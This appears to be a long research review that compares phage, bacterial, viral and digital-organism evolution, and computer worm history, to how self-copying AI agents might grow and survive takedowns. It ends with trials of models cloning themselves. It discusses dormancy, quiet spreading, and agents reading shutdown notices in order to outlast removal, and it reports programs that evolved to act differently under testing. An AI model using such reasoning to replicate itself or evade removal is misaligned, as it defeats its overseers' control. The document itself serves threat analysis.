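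The results of the 2013 study matched its predictions in direction but not in size. Benhamou and colleagues fitted a model to the original data and found that it performed better when it included the delay between infection and bursting.

Phages that always kill their host, and so never lie dormant in it, also show this pattern. They can burst a cell early and release few viruses, or wait and release more. Abedon, Hyman and Thomas (2003), in *Experimental Examination of Bacteriophage Latent-Period Evolution as a Response to Bacterial Availability*, found that a phage that burst cells early could win only when bacteria were plentiful, at about 10 million or more per millilitre.

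At every stage in the chemostats, the virulent strain made up a larger share of the free viruses than of the latent ones, so counting only free viruses would have exaggerated its success. Similarly, a defender who noticed only the AI agents that were actively spreading could overestimate how common fast copiers were.

The comparison with agents works best if a copy that occupies a machine keeps other copies out, as a latent lambda does in its cell. If newcomers could displace the occupants, aggressive copying might remain worthwhile even when every machine was full. Berngruber and colleagues note that some lambda mutants can infect occupied cells, but that these mutants arise too rarely to affect a short experiment.

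### Waiting out an antibiotic

Many antibiotics kill only growing cells, so a bacterium can survive by not growing. In 1944 Joseph Bigger called the few cells that survive an antibiotic without being resistant to it "persisters". When these cells grow again, nearly all their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population. *Cell-to-Cell and Patient-to-Patient Variability in Antimicrobial Resistance* attributes the length of tuberculosis treatment, six months or more, largely to persisters that survive the first weeks of drugs.

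In 2004, Nathalie Balaban and colleagues watched single *E. coli* cells in narrow channels before, during and after antibiotic treatment. They found that dormant persister cells were already present before the antibiotic arrived, and that cells switched at random between the normal and persister states. *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence* adds that bacteria can also respond to an antibiotic in some situations, but that persisters mostly match the random switching described earlier.

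*Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* puts the dormant share of a fast-growing population at 0.0001%, or one cell in a million. In Cohen's model, if active cells double each generation and a sweep kills all of them, that share would be best when a sweep came once in two million generations, or about every 76 years at 20 minutes per generation. Real bacteria differ from the model in many ways, and notably, persisters do not wake up on schedule every generation. But the calculation makes it hard to assume that selection set the share as insurance against frequent antibiotics.

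Some biologists doubt that selection set the fraction of cells that are persisters. *Persister Cells* gives a wider range for this fraction, from one cell in a thousand to one in a million, and argues that persisters could plausibly result from neutral drift, in which changes spread by chance and bring no advantage. An occasional fault that stops a cell from growing could protect it from an antibiotic even if the fault had not evolved for that purpose. Agents that happened to be crashed or offline during a takedown might survive in the same way.

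A share this small is also useful only in a large population. A billion bacteria would include about a thousand persisters, but a thousand agents with the same share would have a 0.1% chance of including a dormant copy.

An experiment from Balaban's laboratory gives much stronger evidence that selection can shape dormancy. In 2014 Ofer Fridman and colleagues exposed *E. coli* to very high doses of the antibiotic ampicillin once a day, for 3, 5 or 8 hours depending on the population. After each dose they washed the survivors and let them grow in fresh medium for the rest of a 23-hour cycle. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* reports that after at least 8 or 10 cycles, the average lag time (how long a dormant cell takes to start growing in fresh medium) had lengthened to roughly match the duration of the antibiotic exposure.

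Cells that started growing too soon died, and those that waited too long were outgrown, so no cell had to measure how long the exposure lasted. Suppose the antibiotic lasts 5 hours and growing cells double every 20 minutes. By the time a cell that waits 8 hours starts growing, a cell that started at 5 hours has doubled nine times and has 512 descendants.

The longer lag was inherited, unlike the persister state. *Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment* reports eight mutations across the evolved strains, and reversing three of them restored the ancestral lag. The results average only two replicates for each length of exposure. A fixed wait worked well here because the exposure was the same length every day. If the length had varied unpredictably, no single wait would have been right, and a population with a range of waiting times might have done better. Similarly, takedowns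 that always lasted the same number of days could favour agents that stayed dormant for slightly longer, if the dormant copies survived and waiting times varied among agents.

### Random switching and signals

Even if persisters are an accident, bet-hedging can evolve from scratch. In 2009, Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues set out to produce it in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They moved 12 lines back and forth between shaken and still flasks, and at each stage passed on only bacteria whose colonies looked different from the type that stage had started with. Most lines kept evolving a new appearance by mutation. In two, however, bacteria evolved that switched at random between two appearances, so they could produce a suitable type each time without a new mutation.

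One of these switching strains had nine mutations. The last one caused the switching, but it was an advantage only because of earlier mutations. This suggests that the evolution of random switching can depend on a lineage's history, and that most lineages may not evolve it even when it would help.

Whether this counts as bet-hedging depends on how strictly one defines the term. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists several generally accepted criteria, including that genetically identical cells switch back and forth between states and that the switching helps when conditions change unpredictably. Beaumont's bacteria met the first criterion, but it is less clear whether they met the second, because the experimenters rewarded a change of appearance at every stage.

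Some phages switch in response to information instead of at random. In 2017 Zohar Erez and colleagues reported that certain phages of *Bacillus* bacteria release a small protein fragment when they infect a cell. *Social Bacteriophages* explains that when few phages are present, little of the fragment accumulates, and newly arriving phages kill their hosts. As infections multiply, the fragment builds up and blocks a gene that inhibits latency, so later phages tend to become latent. Selection produced the same shift from killing to latency in the lambda chemostats, but a single strain of these phages can make it within one epidemic without genetic change.

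*Repeated outbreaks drive the evolution of bacteriophage communication* presents a model in which signalling evolves when phages repeatedly cause outbreaks. The signal is useful only if hosts are sometimes plentiful and sometimes scarce, as they are when outbreaks recur. *Timescales modulate optimal lysis–lysogeny decision switches and near-term phage reproduction* cites modelling in which phages that signal outcompete those that don't, particularly once hosts become scarce.

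Abedon (2017), in *Communication between Viruses Guides Lysis–Lysogeny Decisions*, points out that biologists had known of other forms of communication between infected cells, including T4's delay in bursting, for decades before this signalling system was discovered. *Antagonistic interactions between phage and host factors control arbitrium lysis–lysogeny decision* reports that the system is widespread in a large group of bacteria and also occurs in plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass between cells.

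The phage signal measures crowding rather than danger. An agent that counted rival copies could similarly slow its copying as resources ran short, but it could not tell from the count that a provider was about to retire a model.

### Myxoma and HIV

The myxoma virus lost some of its virulence within a few years of its release among Australian rabbits, but the rabbits were evolving too. In the 1950s, the virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues caught young wild rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them in the laboratory with the same moderately virulent strain. The strain killed about 90% of the rabbits at first, and about 25% of those caught after seven epidemics.

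The virus then changed again. A mild strain might affect a resistant rabbit too little to spread well, so resistance could favour more aggressive strains. In 2017 Peter Kerr, Andrew Read and colleagues tested viruses collected in the 1990s on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. They reported that many of the viruses were extremely lethal and that some caused a collapse like septic shock.

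Intermediate virulence therefore did not last. Death rates among wild rabbits could have understated how harmful the virus had become, because the rabbits had become more resistant. If agents adapted to well-defended servers, their success rate there might likewise stay level while they became more dangerous to servers without those defences.

The evidence from HIV is observational and comes from patient records. After the first weeks of infection, the amount of virus in an untreated person's blood tends to settle at a level that can differ more than a thousandfold between people. People with more virus infect others at a higher rate but develop AIDS sooner. In 2007 Christophe Fraser and colleagues combined these two effects to estimate how many people a carrier at each virus level would infect over the whole infection. The total was highest at an intermediate level of roughly 30,000 virus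 particles per millilitre, close to the average in the patient groups they examined.

This fits the virulence tradeoff, but it doesn't prove that selection brought HIV to that level. Part of the variation comes from the patients rather than the virus. HIV also evolves inside each person, where the fastest-multiplying variants may become the most common even if they spread less well between people. Fraser's measure is the viral equivalent of lifetime copies, R0, but early infections count for more while an epidemic is growing quickly, so selection could then favour a higher level than the one that maximises the lifetime total.

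### Blind mutation and evolving hosts

In the second lambda experiment, bacteria that resisted the virus took over five of the six chemostats after 40 hours. The clean reversal from virulent to latent therefore describes only the period before the hosts had changed much. Providers of computing power can change much faster than bacteria or rabbits. A company doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation to fix a flaw, and it can install the fix on every machine it runs. Such a fix could act as a sweep, ending the competition between two lineages before either displaces the other.

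Mutations are also undirected. Beaumont's switching strain needed nine of them, and nothing steered the first eight towards switching. By contrast, an agent that could rewrite its own instructions might adopt random switching, a longer wait or a slower pace of copying in a single edit. It might also make an edit that no series of useful small steps would produce, or a mistaken one.

Microbes don't always evolve quickly outside simple experiments. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* followed a phage through mixed communities of compost microbes for 40 weeks. The researchers detected no evolution in the phage in closed communities, despite huge outbreaks. When they let microbes move between communities, existing phage types exchanged genes, and new types spread and replaced the old ones. Agents that borrowed files from other lineages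 might also change faster than isolated ones. If so, the number of copies in a lineage would be a poor guide to how fast it changes.

An agent might learn of a threat in advance by reading a provider's rules or a public notice that a model will be shut down on a certain date. A bacterium cannot examine an antibiotic before it arrives, and a phage can learn about its surroundings only through a few chemical signals. Defenders who obtain the files of a text-file agent can also read its instructions and look for weaknesses that its other copies share, whereas Fenner's rabbits could adapt to the myxoma virus only by surviving it.

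## Experiments on copying molecules and programs

Even in a laboratory flask, a virus has to enter a cell, build new viruses and survive until it finds another host. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed almost all of these demands to see what would happen to molecules that only had to multiply as fast as possible. Of all the experiments on copying, theirs best fits the prediction that copiers will keep getting faster.

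### Molecules with free materials

The team put the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with the building blocks of RNA and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the liquid to a tube of fresh supplies. They made 74 of these transfers, and by the end they allowed only 5 minutes between them, which favoured molecules that the enzyme finished copying early.

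The RNA needs genes for the virus's coat and for part of the copying enzyme when it multiplies inside a bacterium, but in the tube it needed only the stretches that the enzyme recognises. By the last transfer the molecules had lost 83% of their length, and new ones formed 15 times as fast. About a sixfold gain came from their shorter length, and the rest came from the enzyme adding building blocks 2.6 times as fast.

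The molecules lost other abilities early on. After the fourth transfer, Mills and colleagues no longer detected any RNA that could produce infectious viruses.

Under these conditions, theory predicts that the type with the highest growth rate, r, will win. Each transfer discarded 92% of the molecules regardless of type and gave the rest new supplies, so a molecule couldn't gain anything by lasting longer or using fewer supplies.

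Self-copying agents would face similar conditions if every copy had free hosting and free use of a model, and if takedowns were random. Selection would then favour copies that dropped any work that didn't help them multiply, such as looking for paid jobs. If the free hosting ended, they might be unable to keep multiplying, just as the shortened RNA would be outside its tube. But their files might not get shorter, because a text-file agent's defining files already take a fraction of a second to send, and cutting them would save almost no time.

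### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Random errors in copying and in the stored code produced variation.

People often remember Tierra for programs that became shorter, but the direction depended on how Ray shared out processor time. If a program half as long needs half as many steps to copy itself, the sharing rule decides whether being short helps:

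| Processor time per turn | How often a half-length program copies itself | What happened in Ray's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all programs | Twice as often | Small parasites spread |
| Proportional to length | Equally often | Lengths stayed near 80, then jumped to 400–800 |
| More than proportional to length | Less often | Programs grew, in one run past 23,000 instructions |

The parasites arose when Ray's program mismeasured its own length. The program marked its end and its copying code with short patterns of instructions, and a single flipped bit could make the second marker identical to the first. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced offspring without the copying code. Tierra let programs run one another's code but not overwrite it, so these offspring could still multiply by using a neighbour's copying code.

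A parasite had less to copy, but it needed hosts nearby. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to reproduce, and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray started one community with host programs of 20 different lengths, and only 8 lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he ran the same community with a parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

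In longer runs, some programs evolved a way to take over a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct, which left a community of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because each used part of its neighbour's code. Later, programs of 27 instructions got between them and captured their processor time. As with restraint, high relatedness allowed cooperation to spread but did not protect it from a new variant that exploited it.

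### The rule that deleted old programs

Ray also had to decide how programs would die. He told the University of Delaware Messenger that without deletions they would live forever and leave no room for new ones. When memory was about 80% full, a routine he called the reaper began deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, so a program's position depended mainly on its age. Making errors also moved a program up the queue, and successfully carrying out certain difficult instructions could move it down.

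This rule left little opportunity for a slow life history. If the reaper simply deleted the oldest program at each birth, a program in a population of 375 would survive until 375 others had been born. An average program makes one copy in that time. Ray did find that programs in a newly filled memory usually reproduced only once before dying. A variant that took 10% longer than the rest to copy itself would usually be deleted just before it finished, and it could extend its life only by avoiding errors.

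A provider that closed its oldest accounts whenever it ran out of room would put agents in the same position as Tierra's programs. If it closed accounts for missed payments instead, agents could survive longer by keeping money in reserve. Tierra can't show how selection would act on saving, because its programs receive processor time without earning it and cannot save it.

### Slower programs that break less often

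Long programs were also more prone to copying errors. At Ray's usual settings, a program of 80 instructions made one error in every 12 to 31 offspring, while a program of 800 instructions made one in every one to three. Two communities died out after their programs had grown that long, and Ray suggested that the programs could no longer reproduce accurately enough to persist.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), the biologist Claus Wilke and colleagues tested how errors affect competition. They used Avida, a later system in which each program has its own protected memory and can earn extra processor time by performing calculations. This extra time is the closest thing to income in any of these systems, although the experimenter decides which calculations earn it and how much they earn.

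Wilke's team bred two populations from each of 40 different programs, under identical conditions except that one population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the program that became most common at the low rate copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as the one that became most common at the high rate. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough.

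The slower programs won because mutations did them less harm, so more of their offspring worked well. Caltech compared the fast programs to a group on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction leads downhill, and the slower ones to a group on a lower, flatter peak. The researchers called the result "survival of the flattest". The competitions show what happens when speed and robustness conflict, but they don't show how often that occurs, because the researchers chose the 12 pairs for their difference in speed.

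High mutation rates can also make programs more robust to mutations over time. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami followed digital organisms as they adapted to a high mutation rate, and found that in many cases up to 30% of mutations came to have no effect.

For AI agents, careless self-editing would probably cause more damage than copying errors, because computers can copy files almost perfectly and check the result. Suppose each agent in a fast lineage makes 3 copies a month and each agent in a robust lineage makes 2. Each new copy inherits some untested edits to its instructions. An edit disables a copy half the time in the fast lineage and a fifth of the time in the robust one.

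| Edits per copy | Working copies a month, fast lineage | Working copies a month, robust lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

At two edits per copy, a fast agent pays for three new copies a month and gets fewer than one that works. But unlike Wilke's programs, an agent could test each copy before giving it money, or return to an earlier version of its files. Small errors may also do less harm to plain-language instructions than to program code, since a language model can usually follow a sentence with a misspelled word.

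*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also includes the computer scientist Charles Ofria's account of an Avida experiment in which he tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Unexpectedly, programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made the inputs random, and programs evolved that did their speed-boosting calculations only some of the time, so some passed the test and then copied faster outside it.

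### Copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. The system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. It did not score or reward any string. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over within 16,000 rounds.

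However, a working copier often failed to spread. When the researchers added one handwritten copier to a random population, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time the copier was in the second position of its pair, where the other string's code could destroy it before it ran. Like a rare variant with positive invasion fitness, it could disappear before its advantage made it common.

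Some of the researchers have since revised their account of where the copiers came from. In 2024 they attributed the copiers mainly to the way programs rewrote one another, and they could detect copiers only after a takeover. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a test that identifies individual copiers. The original system went through about 5 million programs on average before the first copier appeared. Generating strings completely at random took 29 million strings, but choosing half the characters from the language's working commands reduced this to 450,000. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

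Knierim and colleagues conclude that copiers can arise without any interaction between programs but need interaction to take over. The difficulty of producing a copier is therefore a poor guide to how well it will spread. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copiers appear in a one-instruction language called SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions, but a handwritten copier often took over quickly.

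Another version of the system produced a tradeoff that nobody had designed. Its programs shared one long strip of memory, and the computer started running code at random places in it. Starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The copiers that evolved tended to have a long stretch of useless code before the short stretch that did the copying. The useless code made a bad start less likely, but it also reduced the number of copies the program could make. It would not have helped in this way if the computer had always started at the beginning of a program.

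### Programs that a language model rewrites

In all these systems, changes to the programs are blind. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and the company Sakana AI instead asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write programs and improve them. The programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a search procedure kept the best program of each behavioural type, and the overall winner joined the opponents that the next round's programs had to beat.

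Programs score points by surviving. In a battle between two programs, 2 points accrue evenly over time, and the programs still running share them as they accrue. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. Copying raises a program's score only if it helps the program survive or eliminate its opponents.

On average, the best Core War programs started many parallel processes while using little of the memory. The simulated computer runs one instruction per program at each step, however many processes the program has, so a program with 100 processes runs each at a hundredth of the speed. Spreading a fixed amount of computing this thinly was a good way to survive because an opponent has to stop every process to win. This may not work for AI agents. A Core War process can run very slowly without dying, but an agent that receives too little money loses its server.

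The choice of opponents also affected what evolved. Programs that the model improved against a single human-written opponent defeated or tied only 28% of human-written programs on average. Programs evolved against a series of earlier winners did better against opponents they had never met. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained different and the trend was weak. When new programs had to beat up to ten previous winners instead of just the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners fell by 77%.

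The earlier winners never change, so a new program meets no opponent that adapts to it. There is also no defender trying to keep the computer usable for other purposes. A company might close a free service or tolerate some losses to keep its customers, but neither the reaper nor a Core War opponent has such options.

The language model adds some foresight, since it has learned what program code is for and can avoid many pointless changes. But it isn't given the results of the battles, and it isn't itself copied or deleted. Kumar and colleagues say the results would be easy to add. A self-copying agent that edited its own files could read the record of its earlier copies before changing them.

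## The record of computer worms and botnets

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. Unlike the programs in Tierra, Avida and Core War, it runs on computers whose owners want it removed. Worms and computer viruses are the main examples of self-copying software that has spread in the wild while people tried to remove it. Many worms build botnets, which are populations of infected machines that can be commanded by whoever controls them.

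| Outbreak | Early growth | Largest measured size | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled every 37 minutes | 359,000 | Stopped within a day, returned 12 days later |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Many networks blocked its traffic within an hour |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Reached its peak in about two years | Several million | Nearly a million left in 2014 |
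| Mirai, 2016 | Doubled every 75 minutes | 600,000 | About 100,000 left three months after the peak |
| Emotet, from 2014 | Unknown | 1.6 million in ten months | Police dismantled it in January 2021, but it was back that November |
| Kimwolf, from 2025 | Over a million in months | 1 to 2 million or more | Police seized its servers in March 2026, but it was active again by August |

These sizes are rough, partly because internet providers keep changing their customers' addresses. Moore, Shannon and Brown reported in *Code-Red* (2002) that two million addresses spread the worm over two weeks, but only 143,000 did so in the busiest ten minutes.

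### Two fast worms and a slow one

Slammer was the fastest worm yet seen when it appeared in January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds. Their longer account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that it infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. After about three minutes, its copies were competing for network capacity, which slowed its growth. Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red but probably infected fewer machines. Faster copying made it run out of vulnerable machines sooner but could not increase how many there were.

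Slammer also disrupted cash machines and airline flights, so people noticed it at once. Networks put up filters, which relieved the congestion but came too late to protect computers from infection. A worm can spread fast without staying visible, however. Moore and colleagues write that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected computers.

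Code Red comes closest to a controlled comparison because its two versions differed in only one respect. The first appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly because a flaw wasted most of its copying attempts. The second lacked the flaw and infected 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July.

The first version spread slowly but did not stay hidden, since a security company had records of its attacks by 13 July. This is a poor test of the case for slow copying, which holds that a slow copier attracts less attention because it makes fewer attempts. The first version made just as many attempts, but its flaw meant that they produced less growth.

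Both versions of Code Red stopped spreading on the 20th of the month. The fast one started again on 1 August and had reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. Moore and colleagues think this figure was lower than in July because machines had been patched. Restarting a machine removed the worm but left the machine open to reinfection, so in the theory's terms it counts as removal. Patching lowered the carrying capacity, because no copy could infect a patched machine.

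The pause gives some support to the idea that self-copying programs are removed more slowly while they are quiet. The researchers tested a sample of the originally infected machines every day. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. The share rose from 32% to 64% once the worm was spreading again.

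An unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began infecting the same kind of machine on 4 August. It waited a day on each machine before spreading, but it survived a restart. That October, another group reported three CodeRedII probes for every one from Code Red. The difference may reflect the success of later reproduction and longer life, but each CodeRedII copy could also make more attempts at once and aimed most of them at nearby networks, so the ratio of probes may differ from the ratio of infected machines.

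### Conficker's long decline

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, also spread very quickly, but it lasted for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the worm's history in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Defenders had taken over the internet addresses that its copies contacted for instructions, which cut off the worm's owners and let researchers count the copies.

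Microsoft released a patch shortly before Conficker appeared, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a copy lasts a little over two years on average, and about a tenth of the population remains after five years. The related arrests came in 2011, too late to have started the decline.

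Conficker doesn't fit neatly with either prediction about AI agents, because it copied itself quickly and its copies were also hard to remove. After defenders cut off its owners, the copies did little that anyone would notice, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought them too harmless to clean up. The population shrank for most of that time, so Conficker's later years are evidence of how long neglected copies can survive, but not of how well an inconspicuous lineage can grow.

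### Mirai's short-lived copies

Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017 in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. It reached 64,500 devices in 20 hours and then held at 200,000 to 300,000. Because restarting a device removed Mirai, the botnet needed a steady supply of new infections to stay that size.

The source code became public at the end of September, and rival operators soon produced dozens of variants. The original strain still dominated in early October but gave way to two newer ones in the middle of the month. In late November, a variant that could infect another type of router briefly pushed the total number of infections to 600,000. The total then fell, probably because a German telephone company patched its routers, and by the end of February only about 100,000 infections remained. One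 Colombian network had lost 98.5% of its infections since September, which suggests that the network's owner had intervened.

Mirai also removed rival infections, including other Mirai variants, from the devices it took over. In the chemostats, virulent phages lost their advantage once nearly every cell carried a latent virus that blocked new infections. A Mirai variant, by contrast, could still gain from spreading aggressively when most vulnerable devices were already infected, because it could take devices from its rivals.

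The Mirai lineage has lasted far longer than any of its copies. Poireault (2026) reported another descendant in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* in August 2026, ten years after the original. But people kept the lineage going by reusing the published code.

### The epidemic threshold

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted a model of infectious disease to work out when a computer virus can persist. In its simplest form, the model is

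di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

An infected machine infects others at rate β when all the rest are clean. It is cleaned at rate δ and can then catch the virus again. The virus persists only if β is greater than δ, a condition called the epidemic threshold. Above the threshold, the infected share of machines, i, settles at 1 − δ/β. For example, if β is 0.6 a month and δ is 0.3, the infected share settles at one half. If δ rises to 0.6 or more, the virus dies out.

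The ratio β/δ equals lifetime copies, R0. The equation is a form of the logistic equation, with a growth rate of β − δ and a carrying capacity of 1 − δ/β. Spreading faster or lasting longer therefore raises both. A tradeoff appears only if faster spreading also leads to faster clean-up.

This version assumes that every machine has about the same number of contacts. In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed how much the threshold depends on that assumption. In their model, an infection persists if

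(rate of spread along one link) ÷ (clean-up rate) > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. If every machine has 8 links, the threshold is 1/8, or 0.125. If 99% of machines have 4 links and 1% have 400, the average is still about 8, but the threshold falls to about 0.005. The few well-connected machines catch the infection easily and pass it to hundreds of others.

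In some networks where connections are very unevenly distributed, the epidemic threshold approaches zero as the network grows. No uniform clean-up rate could then eliminate an infection, although the infection might remain very rare. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed this to explain why some computer viruses had survived for long periods at very low levels. A rare strain might therefore persist without being good at hiding. They later showed that protecting the best-connected machines first can restore the threshold.

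The result matters most for viruses that spread through existing contacts, such as email viruses. Code Red's second version and Slammer targeted machines at random, so Kephart and White's simpler model suits them better.

### How quickly people clean up

In a 2019 paper, Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of a Dutch internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, restricting their internet access until they dealt with the infection. It emailed others and did not notify a control group. The table lists the results alongside Conficker's and converts each into the average lifetime of a copy, assuming a constant clean-up rate.

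| Infection | Share removed | Average life of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, quarantined customers | 92% in two weeks | 5 to 6 days |
| Mirai, customers nobody told | 58–74% in two weeks | 10 to 16 days |
| Conficker, fastest countries | Over 50% in a year | Under 18 months |
| Conficker, median country | 37% in a year | Just over 2 years |
| Conficker, slowest countries | 23% in a year | Nearly 4 years |

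The range for customers who were not told about their infections covers the control group and two other networks. Many of these infections may have disappeared when someone restarted the device.

Quarantine shortens a Mirai copy's average life by about a half to two-thirds. If copies spread at a constant rate, quarantine cuts the number of new copies each one makes by at least as much, so a strain that had been making 1.5 new copies per copy would fall below the one it needs to sustain itself. Bonifacic reports that Anthropic suggests a similar measure against AI worms.

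Telling people about an infection achieved much less. Çetin's emails had no measurable effect, and Asghari and colleagues found no sign that national anti-botnet centres sped up the removal of Conficker. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers.

Çetin's team saw test devices catch Mirai again within minutes, but only about 5% of the customers who had removed it caught it again in the next five months. The team found no satisfactory explanation for the difference, though the typical household may have been much less exposed than the test devices were.

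### Populations that came back

Emotet spread mainly by email, and its operators earned money by installing other criminals' software on infected machines. Police counted about 1.6 million infected IP addresses between April 2020 and January 2021. They seized Emotet's servers in January 2021 and used them that April to remove it from infected machines. It reappeared in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines TrickBot already controlled. This was closer to recolonisation from outside than to dormancy, in which a lineage's own inactive copies become active again.

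Kimwolf is a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. It became highly active in August 2025, according to Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices*, which attributes the estimate of 2 million to the security company Synthient. FastNetMon's *KimWolf DDoS botnet operator arrested* gives investigators' lower figure of more than one million. According to The Herald, Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf as the basis for their rough calculation of how far an AI worm could spread.

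Authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind Kimwolf and three other botnets in March 2026 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Canadian police arrested the alleged operator in May. But in August, Bada (2026) reported in *Boîtiers Android TV* that a new version had been running since February, a month before the takedown. CyberMaterial also cites court records indicating that Kimwolf had resumed operation. The surviving copies may have been active ones that the takedown missed.

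KrebsOnSecurity reports that in November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a different botnet of 1.3 million Android TV boxes that came with malicious software installed. It could grow through sales, without any copying between machines.

### Whether slower or quieter strains lasted longer

The record contains little evidence that slow copying itself helps a worm or botnet. Code Red's slow version gained no obvious advantage, and Conficker spread explosively before persisting for years. The evidence that quietness helps is somewhat stronger, since owners were slow to patch their machines while Code Red was paused and slow to remove Conficker once it was doing so little. But Kimwolf took part in record-breaking attacks and still survived a takedown.

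We can't use six outbreaks over 25 years to separate the effect of a strain's life history from the effects of everything else that changed, including the kinds of machines infected. Many owners of office computers install patches, while few people think of updating a TV box. Such differences can matter a lot, since the same worm, Conficker, disappeared more than twice as fast in some countries as in others.

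Worm and botnet operators' motives changed too. Slammer carried nothing that could earn money, Conficker's operators used it to sell fake antivirus software, and Kimwolf's rented out their victims' internet connections. A device can bring in rent for as long as it stays infected, so an operator has a reason to prefer lasting copies whether or not selection favours them.

People also supplied most of the variation. Michael Bailey, who helped write the Mirai study, told Bonifacic that each new type of hardware required human work. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports the security firm XLab's finding that the same people ran Kimwolf and an earlier botnet, Aisuru. If Kimwolf displaced Aisuru, this was more like a company replacing an old product than one lineage outcompeting another.

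### Strains missing from the record

Quiet strains that died early probably left no trace, so the known ones make quiet strains look more durable than they are. Suppose that 20 of every 100 quiet strains last a year, and that people eventually notice half of those but only 5% of the rest. The record will then contain 14 quiet strains, of which 10 (71%) lasted a year, compared with 20% of all quiet strains.

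Strains that spread only slightly faster than people remove them probably often die out early. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a strain that starts from one machine has a 91% chance of dying out early if its R0 is 1.1, and a 33% chance if its R0 is 3.

Undetected strains bias the record in the opposite direction, because some of them may be the most durable. Known strains can also be undercounted, as the Code Red and Mirai counts included only machines that were actively trying to infect others and missed any copies that had stopped. To correct for these gaps, we would need to know what fraction of short-lived and long-lived quiet strains people find, and we can't calculate that from the found strains alone.

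## Trials of self-copying AI agents

In a laboratory trial, researchers can count the copies that fail as well as those that spread, whereas the record of computer worms leaves out many that died early. However, most trials of AI agents have measured only how often an agent copies itself when told to. A few also measured how long a copy takes to make, or what it inherits. As far as the published accounts show, nobody tried to remove the copies.

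### How often copying succeeds

The first trials gave the agents favorable starting conditions. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes a preprint from Fudan University in China, in which researchers told two open models of about 70 billion parameters each to clone themselves. One made a working copy in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9 of 10. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Pan and colleagues later reached a 70% success rate with a model less than half that size, but gave it direct access to the machine it had to copy itself to.

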